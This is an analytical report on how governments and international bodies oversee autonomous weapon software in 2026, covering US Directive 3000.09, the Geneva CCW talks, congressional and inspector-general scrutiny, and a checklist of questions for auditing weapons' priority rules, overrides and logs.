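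Joining the Protocol doesn't guarantee good reviews. During talks in Geneva, Ukraine's delegate said that some states outside it have effective procedures while some members have none, according to the automatic transcripts in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). The United States has not joined but reviews its weapons under its own policy. A separate United Nations transcript records Turkey, another non-member, saying that each state should conduct reviews according to its own obligations.

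Britain has joined the treaty that requires these legal reviews, whereas an American administration could change much of its process by rewriting a policy. Lawyers at the Ministry of Defence's Development, Concepts and Doctrine Centre carry out the British reviews. Since 2024 a ministry rulebook, JSP 936, has also required defence organisations to name a senior officer responsible for AI.

### Senior approval in the United States

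Directive 3000.09 adds a second check for some weapons. Three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development begins. The under secretaries for policy and for acquisition and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must then approve it before it is fielded. They check the design against the directive's requirements, including the fallback duties described earlier, and can ask for evidence that a court might never obtain.

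But many weapons don't need this approval. The directive exempts semi-autonomous weapons. It also exempts operator-supervised systems that defend an occupied base or a crewed vehicle against sudden or massed attacks, if they target objects, not people. An American version of the depot interceptors would probably qualify for the second exemption, since 30 soldiers worked at the depot and an operator had an abort button. It would still need a legal review and tests, but the most senior officials might never ask about its priority rules.

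The Deputy Secretary of Defense can also waive senior review, though not legal review, in cases of urgent military need. The Pentagon does not routinely publish its approvals or waivers, so outsiders can't tell how often it uses this exception.

It is unclear whether the directive changed in 2026. The June presidential memorandum set an early September deadline for updating the policy. Military Times, reporting on a 16 September hearing, still described the 2023 edition as the rule in force, so if officials had finished an update by then, they had not made it widely known. Congressional committees should learn of any change before the public does, because the defence policy act for 2024 requires the Pentagon to notify them within 30 days of changing the directive.

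Annett and Giordano (2025), in *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence in Armed Conflict*, called for the directive to be revised every two to three years, which would have made a revision due by January 2026. They also want a continuous archive of decision sequences and operator inputs, and warn that "technical performance without auditability reduces command authority to observation". Regular revisions would help the directive keep up with technology, but they could also weaken it, so their value depends on how well each new edition is scrutinized.

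### The congressional hearing and the inspector general's review

The Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a body of the House of Representatives that can't legislate, held the September hearing on military AI and human rights. Military Times reports that Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance, told members that "the approval button alone does not demonstrate the control." She questioned whether someone supervising several systems could recognise a wrong recommendation and intervene before it did harm.

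Mysyshyn wanted testers to check whether operators can interrupt a system under realistic time pressure, and whether people can trace its decisions throughout the system's life. Joseph Chapa, the former officer, suggested asking whether a system relies on statistical inference, what happens when it fails in a particular environment, and whether anyone can audit its decisions. A hand-written priority rule involves no statistical inference, but overseers would still need answers to Chapa's other two questions.

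Amanda Klasing of Amnesty International USA proposed that the Pentagon's annual reports on civilian casualties should state whether AI was involved. Section 1057, the law behind those reports, does not specifically require this. Her proposal would be useful and take little effort, but the reports would still leave out many of the choices discussed here, because software can choose between commands without using AI. If the depot interceptor had followed a plain list of rules, an official could truthfully have reported that no AI was involved. It would be better for the reports to state whether software selected the target or chose between conflicting commands.

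The Pentagon may also lack the means to answer. In May 2026, its inspector general released a review of the department's 2022 programme for reducing civilian harm. The review found that funding for the data platform mentioned earlier had ended, that the programme had lost staff or had them reassigned, and that a senior steering committee had stopped meeting. Federal law still requires the department to run a centre for protecting civilians.

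These findings show that the Pentagon had weakened the programme best placed to notice deaths caused by software, though they don't show that any occurred. Suppose one version of a priority rule contributes to a single bad strike in each of five commands. Each command would probably treat its own case as an isolated accident. An analyst could find the rule the strikes had in common, but would need all five reports and the software versions in one database, and a committee would have to act on the result.

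Outsiders may have to wait months for the findings of a military investigation, as they have since the strike on a school in Minab, in southern Iran. The strike, on 28 February 2026, killed at least 168 people, according to UN and Iranian officials. The school had been part of a Revolutionary Guard compound until a wall, built sometime between 2013 and 2016, separated them. On 12 March, more than 120 House Democrats asked the Pentagon whether AI, including a system called Maven, had helped to identify the school as a target. US military investigators thought American forces had probably carried out the strike, but Military Times reported in September that the Pentagon had still not released their findings. The public therefore can't tell whether the cause was an outdated record, a software recommendation or something else.

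An inspector general has better access than a group of members of Congress writing a letter, but the Defense Secretary can stop an inspector general's investigation to protect operational plans or intelligence. Congress must be notified when this happens. A congressional committee can issue a subpoena, but it usually needs the majority party's support.

### The text agreed in Geneva

The main international talks on autonomous weapons take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 parties. A group of government experts spent 30 days in formal meetings between 2024 and 2026 drafting elements of a possible agreement. Its chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, dates the adoption of the final report to 4 September. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) puts it in the early hours of the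 following day. (The chair had proposed stopping the clock to let delegates finish.)

The chair summarised the agreed, non-binding elements a week later, in a meeting transcribed in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Their contents, and what delegations removed, are directly relevant to whether anyone could examine a choice between conflicting commands.

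The text requires control and human judgement to ensure compliance with the law of armed conflict, and it specifies how people exercise them. An earlier draft listed limits on time, area, target type and number of engagements, and allowed only a human to change a system's targets and mission parameters, according to Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026). Delegates disagreed about how much of such detail survived. Panama regretted the loss of practical guidance on applying judgement and control, while Italy thought the text still contained concrete measures. France listed limits on a system changing its own mission parameters among the missing elements. Those limits matter when commands conflict, because software that can rewrite its mission can also remove an order that would block that mission.

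**Explanation.** People must be able to understand a weapon's use and its anticipated effects in different circumstances. The chair had softened this requirement in a revised draft of 3 September, explaining that states could guarantee that a system can be understood but not that people will understand it, according to a United Nations transcript. The adopted version also dropped the words "predictability", "reliability" and "explainability", Human Rights Watch reports. The remaining requirement concerns effects that people can anticipate, so a state might meet it by showing that an interceptor destroys drones within three kilometres, even if the state cannot explain why the interceptor obeyed one order over another on a given day.

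Delegations also removed "traceability". Britain's delegate had explained that the technical term usually means being able to reconstruct the data and decision logic behind an AI system's output. Britain was willing to drop the word because it considered "explainability" clearer, but the final text contains neither word. The chair's summary includes no duty to keep a decision log.

The text includes measures on responsibility and accountability. In March, Stop Killer Robots (2026), a coalition of campaign groups, welcomed draft language saying that responsibility cannot be transferred to machines. That principle rules out the worst excuse, blaming the machine, but it doesn't establish who should answer for a priority rule. France considered the practical side of accountability unfinished.

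The depot interceptors could probably satisfy the Geneva elements as the chair described them. People had set their limits, an operator could stop them, and their general effects were easy to understand. Checking for those elements would not have revealed the conflict between the two orders.

The definition is less narrow than many campaigners might have feared. Before the adoption, the chair recorded that the definition depends on what a system can do, regardless of what its designers intended. A weapon that can select targets by itself would therefore seem to count even if its crew usually approves each shot. But the definition excludes some attacks in which personnel have chosen a specific group of targets, such as an enemy formation.

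### What governments want next

Supporters of a treaty treat the September text as a basis for negotiation. According to Human Rights Watch, 76 states had backed negotiations by then, including 70 parties to the convention, a majority. Austria complained that a few delegations had made fundamental last-minute changes, and warned that another round of discussion would not settle the remaining issues. South Africa and Switzerland also wanted to negotiate, although Switzerland was open to combining binding and non-binding parts.

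Russia sees no convincing argument for additional restrictions. Its delegate said in September that human control helps to ensure compliance with the law but that each state should decide what form it takes. An outsider would then have no common standard for judging a priority rule. Russia could count a commander's one-time approval of the rule as human control, while another state might require approval for every engagement.

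In March, ThePrint listed the United States and Russia among the opponents of new binding rules. US delegates argued in 2025 that "context-appropriate human judgment and control" was a new term and not a legal requirement, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*. They wanted the group to explain how existing law applies and to identify measures that help states follow it. Their objection has some force, because governments that agree on the word "control" may mean very different things by it. The obvious remedy is to specify what people must be able to do, but Human Rights Watch blames the United States and Russia for weakening some of the provisions that specified this.

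After the adoption, the US delegation supported more work on the review of modified weapons. It proposed subgroups for technical issues and voluntary exchanges about national practice. The exchanges could help reviewers learn from one another, but a state with a poor review process could decline to take part.

The International Committee of the Red Cross wants binding rules that go further than the text. Its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposes banning autonomous weapons that target people and restricting the others to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships. One of its examples is a civilian bus that briefly carried soldiers but had returned to civilian use by the time of the strike. A system still following its original order would be attacking civilians. Limiting target types would reduce such conflicts, whatever priority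 rule the software used.

On 21 November, the convention's Review Conference gave the experts two years to develop an instrument. Anews reports that they can recommend whether it should become a binding protocol, so its legal force is undecided. According to an account relayed in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026), nearly 100 countries had wanted to negotiate binding rules, and the United States was among those opposed. The Swiss foreign ministry called the outcome a significant step forward. The Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity, pointing out that 163 states had backed a call for negotiations in a UN General Assembly committee the month before.

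Both descriptions seem fair. Drafting an instrument is progress after more than ten years of discussion, but the convention decides by consensus, which lets a few states hold back the rest. The convention also has no inspectors to examine a weapon's software, and procedural disputes prevented the conference from reviewing how states were carrying out their existing duties. Any checking of individual systems before 2028 will therefore almost certainly depend on national bodies.

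### What blocks an inquiry

Governments have good reasons to keep some information secret, since an enemy who knows a priority rule can exploit it. But secrecy can also hide ordinary mistakes. In *United States v. Reynolds* (1953), the Supreme Court let the Air Force withhold its report on a bomber crash from the widows of three civilians killed in it, and the justices did not read the report themselves. The report, which became public decades later, described maintenance failures and contained little about the secret equipment on board. A judge or a specialist with a security clearance could read such a document in private. Officials could also disclose which of two commands takes priority without revealing how far away a radar can detect a missile.

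Deborah Brown of Human Rights Watch told the September hearing that information about military AI had often come from journalists and whistleblowers. Their accounts are a poor substitute for access, because reporters may hear about a deadly strike but are unlikely to hear about a near miss.

Trade secrets create a similar problem inside government. At the Geneva talks, Turkey insisted that nothing in the text should require anyone to share source code, training data or proprietary technology. A defence ministry can't easily demand these from a supplier later if its contract didn't include them. UNODA (2026), the UN's disarmament office, lists a briefing on research by the Stockholm institute SIPRI that treats procurement as the point when ministries specify how people and machines will interact. Procurement is also the best time to secure rights to the rules, the logs and the tools for reading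 them, because the supplier still wants the contract.

Software updates can make an approval obsolete. If a review takes three months and the supplier issues an update every month, the weapon will be up to three versions ahead of the one reviewed when the reviewers finish. Repeating the whole review each time would be impractical, so states have tried to define which changes need review. Britain suggested reviewing those with a "material impact" on how a weapon identifies, selects and engages targets, or on its expected effects. The United States later said that the group had run out of time to agree when and how to review modifications.

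Any change to the order of commands should trigger at least a short review, because lives can depend on that order. At the depot, moving airspace limits above protective tasks would have meant swapping two lines. A programmer might not consider that a material change, since the interceptor would recognise and hit drones exactly as before. Such changes are easy to detect, because the kind of code that reveals tampering with a log can also show whether a deployed weapon's rules file differs from the approved one.

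Oversight bodies also need people who can interpret what they receive. If an engineer needs half a day to examine each of the 45 pairs that ten standing orders can form, reviewing one weapon takes 22.5 working days, or about a month. If the weapon is updated monthly, that engineer would have no time for a second weapon unless the reviews covered only what had changed. Chapa called for more AI education across the military, which should help commanders, but legislators and inspectors need their own specialists, or they will depend on the supplier to explain its product.

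### Questions for an overseer

Overseers can ask the following questions without having to read source code. Each can be answered with a document or demonstration, which is easier to check than a verbal assurance.

| Subject | Question | Evidence to request |
|---|---|---|
| Priority rules | Which command wins in each possible conflict, and who decided that? | The full ranking and tie-breaks, with the name of the official who approved them |
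| Priority rules | Whom or what does each limit protect? | A written reason for every limit, from the people who set it |
| Priority rules | Has the ranking changed since approval? | The approved rules file compared with one copied from a deployed weapon |
| Fallbacks | What would the weapon do if its link failed here and now? | A map of its current stored routes, followed by a demonstration with the radio off |
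| Fallbacks | What happens if the preferred fallback is impossible? | A test in which the link and satellite navigation fail together |
| Tests | Which conflicts have testers actually triggered? | A list of pairs and larger combinations, with runs and failures for each |
| Tests | What did the tests leave out? | The test plan and raw results, including abandoned runs |
| Overrides | What is the last moment at which an operator can stop the action? | A timed trial with ordinary operators and several alerts at once |
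| Overrides | Which human commands can the software refuse? | A complete list, and a demonstration of a refusal and what the screen shows |
| Overrides | Do operators notice bad recommendations? | Results from exercises with planted false targets |
| Logs | Can someone independent of the supplier reconstruct a choice? | A replay by an outside engineer, using a log from a recent exercise |
| Logs | How long do records last, and who can delete them? | The retention rules, and an old log retrieved on request |

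A supplier may give a polished answer only because it prepared for the question. The overseer should therefore choose the conflicts for a demonstration at random. If the supplier has rehearsed only ten of the 45 pairs, the chance that five random pairs all come from those ten is about 1 in 4,800.

A few demonstrations can still miss a fault. If five of the 45 pairs have a dangerous ranking, testing five random pairs has a 46 percent chance of including at least one, and testing ten raises the chance to 73 percent. When the written ranking is short enough to read in full, an overseer should go through every pair on paper and use the demonstrations to check that the weapon follows the ranking.
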